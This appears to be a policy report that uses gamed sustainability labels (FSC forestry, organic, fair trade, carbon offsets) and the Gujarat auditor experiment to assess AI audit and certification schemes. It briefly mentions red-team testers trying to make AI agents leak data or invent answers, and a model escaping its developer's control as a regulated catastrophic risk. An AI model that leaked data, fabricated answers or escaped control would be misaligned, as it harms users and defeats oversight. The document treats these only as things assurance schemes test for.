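# What Gamed Sustainability Certification Predicts About Third-Party AI Assurance Labels

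## How a certification label works and how it can be gamed

In certification, an outside firm checks a product, company or project against a written standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The holder can then show a label to its customers. Sustainability labels appear on timber, food, clothing and carbon credits, and most are voluntary. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, describes how sustainability standards grew from none to hundreds within three decades, with certified wood and fair-trade bananas each reaching about half of the British market. Some holders have gamed their labels by getting or keeping them without delivering what users take them to mean.

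Artificial intelligence now has its own audits and labels. They are forms of AI assurance, which is evaluation, audit or certification that should give outsiders justified confidence in claims about an AI system or its developer. People who design AI assurance have looked to older sectors for a model. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, drew on talks with experts in fields including sustainability, aerospace and nuclear safety. In *Certification systems for machine learning*, Matus and Veale (2022) argue for building on sustainability certification in particular. An AI scheme that copies the structure of a forest label may also copy its weaknesses. Which design features let applicants and certifiers game sustainability labels, and do AI labels share them?

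### Why buyers need a third party

Economists sort the qualities of a good by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can see the colour of a shirt before paying and finds out after a few washes whether it keeps its shape. Whether the cotton was grown without pesticides is a credence quality, which a buyer cannot verify even after using the product. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni.

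*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and colleagues, 2011) separates two uses of the term "credence good". In the first, buyers don't know what they need, such as when a car engine makes a strange noise, but they do notice how much the repair helped. In the second, the good has qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. Sustainability labels fall under the second use, because buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it.

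Suppose careful logging makes a plank a tenth more expensive to produce. The plank looks like any other, so a careless logger can claim to log carefully at no extra cost, and buyers who understand this have little reason to pay more to anybody. The careful logger then loses money on every sale. An outside firm that inspects the forest can solve this problem if its approval is hard for careless loggers to get.

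But a buyer who cannot inspect the forest cannot inspect the audit either, so the certificate has credence qualities of its own. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is in the same position, because it can't see what data the developer used or how hard an evaluator tried to make the model fail. Certification schemes respond by adding further parties to oversee the auditor.

### One certificate from application to renewal

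The certification label on timber from Hancock Victorian Plantations (HVP) involves five parties. HVP, which manages about 240,000 hectares in the Australian state of Victoria, most of it planted with pine, is the applicant, meaning a company that seeks or holds a certificate. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is the standard owner, which writes the rules the label stands for. FSC leaves issuing certificates to a certifier, in this case the Californian firm SCS Global Services, whose auditors visit the forest. An accreditation body, Assurance Services International (ASI), approves certifiers and checks their work. The label user is a shopper, retailer or public purchaser who relies on the label and has no contract with any of the other parties.

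An applicant chooses and pays its certifier. FSC's American guide tells companies to contact one or more certifiers, get a cost estimate and a timeline, and sign with the one they prefer. DNV's *FSC CoC Evaluation process description* (2019), a certifier's note for clients, lists charges for the days spent auditing and reporting, a possible certification fee, and a yearly fee that always goes to FSC, so the owner of the standard also earns money from every certificate.

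FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) sets out most of the next steps. It took effect in October 2025, and the HVP audits described below fell under earlier versions. The applicant must disclose any dealings with FSC or other forest schemes in the previous five years, which makes it harder to hide an earlier refusal, and must accept unannounced visits.

Auditors then read documents, visit sites and interview workers and people affected by the logging. When an applicant has several similar forest units, FSC's *Specific Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) requires auditors to visit at least 0.8 × √*y* of them in the main audit, where *y* is the number of units. For 100 units, that means at least 8 in the main audit and at least 4 in each later yearly audit. The stated aim is to give assurance of "no major failure" anywhere in the certified area, which is a good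 deal weaker than what a shopper probably understands by "responsible forestry".

A nonconformity is an auditor's finding that the applicant has not met a requirement. It is minor if the lapse is temporary or isolated and has limited effects, and major if it amounts to a fundamental failure to achieve the requirement's purpose. The applicant has to make a correction, which stops the immediate problem, and take corrective action, which removes its cause. If workers have sprayed a banned pesticide, stopping the spraying is the correction, and changing how the company buys and approves chemicals is the corrective action. For a major nonconformity, both must be in place before the certifier decides. For a minor one, the corrective action can wait until the next yearly audit, so a company can hold a valid certificate while some causes of known problems remain.

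The people who decide whether to certify a forest must have no financial interest in the outcome, and for larger forests at least one outside reviewer reads the draft report of the main audit before they decide. Successful applicants receive a certificate for up to five years and an entry in FSC's public database. For the label to reach a shop, the businesses that process or trade the wood need their own chain-of-custody certificates, under which auditors check records of what comes in and goes out.

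The certifier then carries out a surveillance audit, narrower than the first audit, at least once a year. Where FSC has approved a national risk assessment, the auditor does not have to seek evidence on requirements that the assessment rates as low risk, unless someone makes a substantiated allegation. If the applicant leaves a nonconformity open past its deadline, the certifier must suspend the certificate, and normally withdraws it if the suspension lasts more than twelve months. At renewal the certifier repeats the main audit, but outside review is no longer compulsory.

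HVP has held FSC certification since 2004. Its renewal audit in November 2023 produced two observations, which are early warnings below the level of a nonconformity. The next surveillance audit, in November 2024 and February 2025, produced four minor nonconformities and one major one. The major one was under appeal when ASI (2025) published an assessment of SCS's work. ASI did the assessment because of a complaint about logging on one site. The complainant had first gone to SCS and was unhappy with its answer.

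ASI's team spent three days in the field and visited 15 sites. It concluded that SCS had missed nonconformities with eight indicators of FSC's Australian standard across three successive assessments. One of these concerned how HVP searched for rainforest before logging. HVP screened its land with drone surveys, but ASI held that a knowledgeable ecologist has to check steep, gullied country from the ground. HVP told ASI it did not agree that two disputed sites had any Cool Temperate Rainforest. ASI graded SCS's missed findings as a major nonconformity and kept that grade after SCS disputed points of fact. However, ASI listed the finding as on hold in its report and maintained SCS's accreditation.

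### Four families of label

Forest labels come mainly from FSC and from the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national forest standards. Both labels are meant to assure buyers that wood or paper comes from well-managed forests. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Sustainable Forest Management (SFM) Toolbox* lists the basic requirements of forest certification: obeying the law, written management plans, monitoring to limit damage, adequate working conditions and good relations with people who live nearby. PEFC certifies processors and traders in a similar way to FSC. TÜV NORD CERT's *PEFC CoC Service Description* describes a five-year certificate with yearly surveillance audits. A second person at the certifier must approve the auditor's recommendation.

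Organic labels differ in that their rules are usually set by law. In the European Union and the United States, the law defines what a seller may call organic, and certifiers, many of them private, inspect farms under government supervision. The label certifies how the food was farmed. Farmers may not use genetically modified seed or, apart from listed exceptions, synthetic pesticides or fertilisers, and they must follow rules on livestock. Inspectors check fields, barns, receipts for seed and fertiliser, and sales records. Laboratory tests for residues supplement these checks, since a clean sample cannot prove that the farmer followed the rules all season.

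Fair-trade labels concern the terms of a sale as much as conditions on the farm. Under Fairtrade International, the best-known standard owner, many products carry a minimum price that protects farmers when the market falls. Buyers also pay a premium into a fund that the farmers or workers control. Labour rules cover forced labour, child labour, safety and the freedom to organise. Auditors therefore check contracts and payments along the supply chain as well as visiting farms and cooperatives. Checking that the buyer paid the price and the premium is narrower than checking that farmers earn a decent living, which is what a shopper may take the label to mean.

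Carbon offsets differ from the other labels because the buyer gets a number. One credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project kept out of or removed from the atmosphere. Standard owners such as Verra and Gold Standard approve the calculation methods and keep registries of credits. Auditors check the project's design and later its reported results. Many of those results depend on a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. If the baseline estimates that a forest would release 1,000 tonnes and it releases 200, the project can claim 800 credits. If the forest would really have released only 300 tonnes, just 100 of those credits represent a real reduction. An auditor can measure the forest's actual emissions but not what it would have released without the project.

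### Two ways a label can fail

One kind of failure is a false certificate, which a certifier issues to an applicant that does not meet the standard. CDEI calls this a false positive and worries that it damages trust in sound certificates as well as unsound ones. In the second kind, the applicant meets every requirement and the auditor reports correctly, but the label's users still do not get the result they care about. For example, an offset auditor may apply the approved baseline method correctly and confirm credits for emissions cuts that never happened.

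*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviews an older idea from organisational research called decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. The paper adds that an organisation can carry out a policy faithfully and still miss its purpose. Wijen takes up this second problem, which he calls means-ends decoupling, and expects it mostly where practices are hard to observe and causes are hard to trace.

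He also thinks that fixing one failure can worsen the other. To stop cheating, a standard owner writes concrete, uniform rules that an auditor can check. But uniform rules fit some forests badly, and they discourage managers from using their own judgement about what would help. Wijen and Flowers (2023) later narrow the claim somewhat in *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, where they argue that rigid standards do work when the issue is transparent. AI seems to be near the opaque end, because an auditor can easily confirm that a developer ran a required set of safety tests but would find it much harder to confirm that passing them makes the system safe.

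False certificates are harder to count than the definition suggests. ASI's report on HVP contains far more detail than most outsiders get, but it does not establish whether HVP's certificate was false, because ASI graded the certifier's lapse and not HVP's nonconformities. If HVP's nonconformities were minor, the rules would have let it keep its certificate while it dealt with them.

Fraud also differs from gaming within the rules. Fraud involves deception or a broken rule, such as forged invoices, ordinary grain sold as organic, or a certifier's reports of visits that never happened. ASI suspended one certifier in December 2024 after finding evidence of "ghost audits", according to FSC (2026). An applicant can game the rules without lying by choosing the certifier reputed to be the most lenient, leaving its worst site out of the certificate's scope, or picking the most generous baseline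 that the method permits.

Fraud usually produces a false certificate, and so does a careless audit, even when nobody cheats. Gaming within the rules often produces a true certificate that means less than buyers think. A standard can also miss its goal without being gamed, because the people who wrote it misjudged what would work. These problems need different remedies. Better auditing and penalties can curb invoice forgery, but only the standard's owner can close a loophole in its rules.

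### From a sustainability label to a prediction about AI

A scandal in one industry is weak grounds for expecting another somewhere else. Justifying that inference requires identifying a design feature, explaining how it could produce gaming, showing that this mechanism did produce gaming in a sustainability scheme, and checking whether a given AI scheme has the same feature. For example, when applicants pay their certifiers, the certifiers may go easy on clients who could leave. A story about one lenient auditor shows that this can happen, but a comparison between auditors paid by the applicant and similar auditors paid from another source is much stronger evidence, because it helps separate the effect of payment from other differences between firms.

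An AI scheme with the same feature could be gamed in the same way. This is a prediction about incentives and doesn't prove that anyone has gamed the scheme. A scheme without the feature can't be gamed that way, though it may be open to other kinds of gaming. The prediction is weaker where the mechanism depends on something specific to forests or farms.

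## The AI audit and certification schemes on offer

By December 2026 companies and governments had put forward many AI assurance schemes, but few resemble a forest certification label. Some produce a certificate that a developer can show its customers, while others produce a report for a regulator or an evaluation that anyone can read. Several have no legal force, and others impose no requirements until the end of 2027 or later.

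Who reads the result affects how a developer might game the scheme. Customers usually see only that a company passed, so a developer that wants a label to win sales has a reason to look for the audit that is easiest to pass. A regulator can ask how the auditor reached a conclusion and can punish the developer, so an auditor who finds no problems is valuable to the developer even if customers never hear of the audit. Readers of a published evaluation see the findings, and other researchers can challenge the methods. A developer that fears the outcome would do better to restrict what the evaluator can test or prevent publication of an unwelcome result.

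### Voluntary certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest thing AI has to a general-purpose certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal checks the organisation uses to run its AI work. Applicants can be developers or companies that only use AI. They must assess how their systems could affect people, decide which of the standard's listed controls they need, justify leaving out the others, and audit themselves at planned intervals.

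Private certifiers, not ISO, do the audits and certify organizations, and accreditation bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain approve the certifiers. The audit cycle resembles FSC's, though the certificate lasts three years instead of five. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems.

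Certification is voluntary, although a customer can make it a condition of a contract. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the certifier Schellman had certified its management system. A holder may advertise its certificate, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars it from putting the certifier's mark on a product or implying that the product itself passed. A hospital that sees the certificate can infer that the developer has a procedure for weighing harm to patients, but the certificate doesn't show how often the diagnostic model misses a tumour.

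AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers' calls or issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 with requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the applicant's controls, and testers attack the agent itself, for example by trying to make it leak data or invent answers. The certificate lasts a year, and the holder must repeat the technical tests at least every quarter to keep it.

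AIUC's scheme is voluntary, and holders may advertise their certificates. AIUC also arranges insurance against losses that certified agents cause, so the standard owner has a financial interest in how often those agents fail. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced such a policy in early 2026.

### CE marking under the EU AI Act

Manufacturers put the CE mark on toys, machines and medical devices to declare that they meet EU law. The EU AI Act extends this marking to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The rest are built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

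Most stand-alone systems will not need an outside auditor. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the original rules, under which providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess themselves through a procedure called internal control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would check its own compliance and then apply the CE mark.

Biometrics, the eighth area, can require a notified body, the EU's term for a certifier designated by a national authority. A biometrics provider may choose between a notified body and self-assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a system that conforms to them is legally presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The provider must use a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard, or if neither harmonised standards nor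 common specifications from the Commission exist. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's role, which makes this one of the few cases where the applicant can't choose its auditor.

AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. For many medical devices, this assessment involves a notified body.

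None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the obligations for stand-alone systems, originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, will now take effect on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also amended Article 43 and made it easier for notified bodies to enter the market. A body can now apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. For a transitional period, some bodies already designated under product law may assess high-risk AI while they wait for their AI Act designation.

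Missing standards were one cause of the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Under the original wording of Article 43, all biometrics providers would need a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications were ready in time. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not substitute for the missing standards, because only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity.

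Buyers will see the CE mark, which can be digital if the provider supplies the system online. Under the European Commission's *Article 48*, if a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark and must also appear in promotional material that mentions CE marking. A self-assessed system carries the mark without a number. Few buyers are likely to notice the difference, and fewer still to know that the number indicates an outside assessment.

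### Reports to regulators in Europe and Illinois

The EU handles general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, under separate rules and a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

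Signing the Code of Practice is optional. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a provider can show by other means that it complies with the Act, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The obligations the code covers still bind every provider, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents the code as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not give a provider the presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

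Signatories to the code receive no certification mark. Each signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a model report, in which it includes the findings of any external evaluators or explains why it used none. The public may see a summary. The main reader is therefore a regulator that can ask for more information, unlike someone who sees a certificate on a website.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. California and New York had already passed similar safety laws without an audit requirement. The Act covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

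From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The yearly audit requirement starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first meets the size threshold, whichever is later.

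The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe. If the developer has fallen short, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to commission the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

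An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives more detail about the audit report, which must list the participants, describe the methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. This text lets the developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material before publication, provided the developer describes and justifies the redactions as far as secrecy allows. Illinois awards no mark, although a developer could quote a favourable report in its advertising.

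### Rules for the auditors in California and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. They regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to use them. Under SB 813, the state can designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

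An auditor seeking designation must submit its qualifications and its proposed metrics and methods. The agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. Once designated, an IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in governance or funding that could affect its independence.

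SB 813 does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI in California to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the agency's rules are due. It creates no certificate for AI systems, and the agency must post a notice that publishing its criteria does not mean it endorses any of them. In forest certification terms, California is setting up an accreditation body before anyone has settled the standard its certifiers will apply.

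The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit covers the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An audit for ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 would probably fall outside that definition unless the developer also used it to show legal compliance.

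To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a short description of its services and an account of the standards it applies. The law lists no examination or inspection that the auditor must pass first, but it does require auditors to remain competent and independent. A registered auditor must show its registration number on all advertising for covered audits. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but people who see a state-issued number on an advertisement may well take it as one.

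After a covered audit, the developer receives a signed report. It sets out the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, and any measures that would fix the deficiencies found. It must also describe the audit's limits, including material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Customers would learn a good deal from the description of those limits, but AB 1405 does not require the developer to publish the report.

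The British government has also started with the auditors, though with less legal force. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. The government estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance in the UK and only 84 of them specialised in it, so buyers had little basis for telling good providers from bad. The roadmap compares certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It favours professional certification in the long run but treats the field as too immature for a full scheme now.

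In the nearer term, the government plans a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance firms need from developers. It also plans an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap does not create a certificate for AI products or require developers to buy assurance. If professional certification follows, the individual auditor would hold the credential, and a developer could say only that it had hired a certified auditor.

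### Published evaluations and frontier audits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use tests by outside evaluators to help assess a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The evaluators often have limited access. Their findings may appear in their own report or in the developer's published document about the model. The evaluators usually don't give a pass or fail.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, introduced AEF-1 in late 2025 to try to set minimum standards for third-party evaluations. The standard covers whether the evaluator was independent, what access it had and how openly it can report. It is voluntary and gives developers no product label. Readers can use it to judge how far to trust a published evaluation, a narrower question than whether the model is safe to use.

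*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes something closer to a financial audit. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Independent auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify leading developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover more than one model's test scores and could include how the company protects its models from theft.

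The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the developer is. AAL-1 audits examine particular systems within a limited time and roughly match the best of current practice. The auditor still takes much of the developer's information on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on its word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 reduce that reliance further, up to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

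Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors do not yet have the methods needed for the upper two levels. The scheme is a proposal without legal force. A developer could publish the level of its audit next to the auditor's conclusions, and a careless reader might then take "AAL-2" for a safety rating.

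### Other American proposals of 2026

A bill in Congress would go beyond California's laws. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to impose transparency rules and third-party audits on frontier developers nationwide. The bill would also block states from adding new substantive obligations on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting, so its passage could limit what other states do after Illinois. MLex (2026) reported in September that it had not advanced.

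President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, creating what ML Strategies (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for frontier models before their release. By September, MLex noted, the administration was facing criticism for keeping the details of its assessment regime private. The government may still find such assessments useful, but buyers can hardly treat them as assurance when they cannot see the terms.

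Other states are still preparing. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license independent auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the commission's study works as intended. MLex lists Connecticut among the states with working groups or pilot programmes.

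OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois Act and both California measures while pressing Congress for national rules. BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was building an auditing regime before the standards for it existed, and the objection has some merit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that researchers still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, whoever runs them.

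### The schemes side by side

Of the schemes below, only ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 already give developers an outside auditor's certificate to show their customers.

| Scheme | What is assessed | By whom | Voluntary or required | What the applicant may display | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Private certifier, with ISO/IEC 42006 setting its requirements | Voluntary | Certificate, but no mark on products | In use |
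| AIUC-1 | AI agent and its maker's controls | Auditor and technical testers | Voluntary | Certificate | In use |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI system | Provider itself or a notified body | Required | CE mark, with a number if a notified body took part | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose model with systemic risk | External evaluators, with two exceptions | Voluntary code under a binding law | No mark; report to the AI Office | In use; Commission enforces the Act since August 2026 |
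| Illinois Act | Developer's compliance and internal controls | Independent third party | Required for large frontier developers | No mark; redacted report published and sent to the state | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditor's fitness to be an IVO | State agency | Voluntary | No product mark; designation belongs to the auditor | Signed; rules due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered AI auditor | Registration required for auditors; no general duty to be audited | No mark; private report, and the auditor advertises its number | Signed; registry and duty to register from January 2029 |
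| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Frontier developer's claims, systems and practices | Independent auditor | Voluntary | Possibly the level and published conclusions | Proposal |
| AEF-1 | Conditions of a third-party evaluation | Evaluators apply it to their own work | Voluntary | No product label; published evaluation | Published |
| UK roadmap | Future competence of assurance professionals | Professional body, not yet chosen | Voluntary | No product label | Government plan |

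## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most AI schemes that use an outside auditor let the developer choose and pay the auditor, just as HVP chose and paid SCS. The developer usually wants to pass the audit. The people who rely on the result want to know whether the developer meets the standard, but they don't choose or pay the auditor.

An auditor who reports a serious failure may lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add that a reputation for leniency also helps an auditor win other clients. Leniency is also cheaper, because if the auditor and client agree on the result beforehand, nobody needs to take measurements, and the auditor can charge less than an honest rival. Even without a bribe, an auditor may give a regular client the benefit of the doubt on every close call and sincerely believe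 that each decision was right.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has failed and can either report the failure or hide it. Let *V* be the profit the auditor expects from the client's repeat business, which it will lose by reporting. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches a false report, and *L* what the auditor loses if that happens. Leaving conscience aside, honesty pays only if

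*p* × *L* > *V*

Suppose an auditor has 15 clients, each worth 10,000 rupees of profit a year for the next two years. Hiding one client's failure to keep its business is then worth 20,000 rupees. If a regulator catches the auditor lying and takes away its licence, the auditor loses all 15 clients, or 300,000 rupees. Honesty is more profitable if the chance of getting caught is above 20,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 7%. If the auditor also saves 26,000 rupees by skipping the measurements, hiding the failure is worth 46,000 rupees, and the chance has to be above about 15%.

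A harsh penalty therefore does little if nobody checks. Raising *p* takes more inspections, which somebody has to fund. A scheme can also reduce *V* by removing the client's influence over the auditor's next job, and the rules on choosing and paying auditors matter most for this.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator let a team of economists change how factories got their auditors. Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them, even though the safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification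 for a false report.

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories, during the 2009 and 2010 audit years. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing system. They assigned an auditor at random to each treated plant and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These unannounced backchecks typically took place about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which readings the engineers would repeat. In the second year, the team also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

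Judging by the prices, auditors probably did little work in an ordinary audit. Plants in the control group paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 to carry out. An auditor who did all the work for the average fee would have lost about 16,000 rupees. Before the experiment, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300.

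The central pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, 5,000 more than a full audit of a textile plant cost. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, but an auditor who did full textile audits now made 12,500 rupees on each if it ranked in the top half and lost 5,000 on each if it ranked in the bottom quarter.

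These changes affected every term of the honesty condition. Random assignment cut *V*, because a plant no longer decided whether its auditor got more work. Backchecks raised *p*. A fee that covered the cost of honest work raised *L* by giving auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

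In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot), but backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

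Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely than those in the control group to report a false pass. Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported more pollution at treated plants than at control plants. So the improvement did not come simply from honest firms choosing to join the treatment.

The treated plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the control plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its toughest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a moderate polluter had less to fear from an honest report. The estimate depends somewhat on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping those readings lowers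 it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the plants' records suggest that the readings were genuine.

These were legally required pollution audits, not labels. In the year before the study, the regulator had ordered the power or water cut off at about a tenth of the plants, so an accurate report could do a polluter serious harm. A shopper who never reads the audit report can't exert that kind of pressure, so the finding about truthful reporting seems more likely to apply to labels than the finding that pollution fell.

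The team also tested the changes only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay had an effect. But it began at every treated plant at the same time, so something else could have caused part of the rise. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that pooled payment works by itself. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

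### What else sways auditors

Supply-chain audits are closer to sustainability labels than the Gujarat audits are, because they check a private code of conduct instead of a legal limit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. This result is consistent with the Gujarat evidence, but payers were not assigned at random, and buyers who pay may differ from other buyers in ways the study could not measure.

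They also found fewer reported violations when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Changing who pays would not remove any of these influences. An audit firm could deal with familiarity by sending different people each time, though each newcomer would have to spend time learning how the factory works.

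Some credit rating agencies earn their fees from the companies they rate, and others from investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake, which is roughly what the honesty condition predicts for a larger *V*.

Some psychologists doubt that incentives can solve the problem. Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate under new terms, which counts against the strongest version of that claim. But they spent about a day at each plant, three times a year. New terms may have less effect on an AI evaluator who has worked closely with the same developer's researchers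 for years.

### Payment rules in the four label families

None of the four label families combines random assignment, pooled fees and backchecks as the experiment did. Forest companies choose among accredited certifiers and pay the one they hire. Carbon projects likewise choose and pay an auditor from the standard owner's approved list. The auditor's report affects how many credits the project can sell, so a lenient report may be worth far more to the project than the audit fee. Verra limits how many years in a row the same auditor can verify a project, which reduces familiarity, but the project still chooses the next one.

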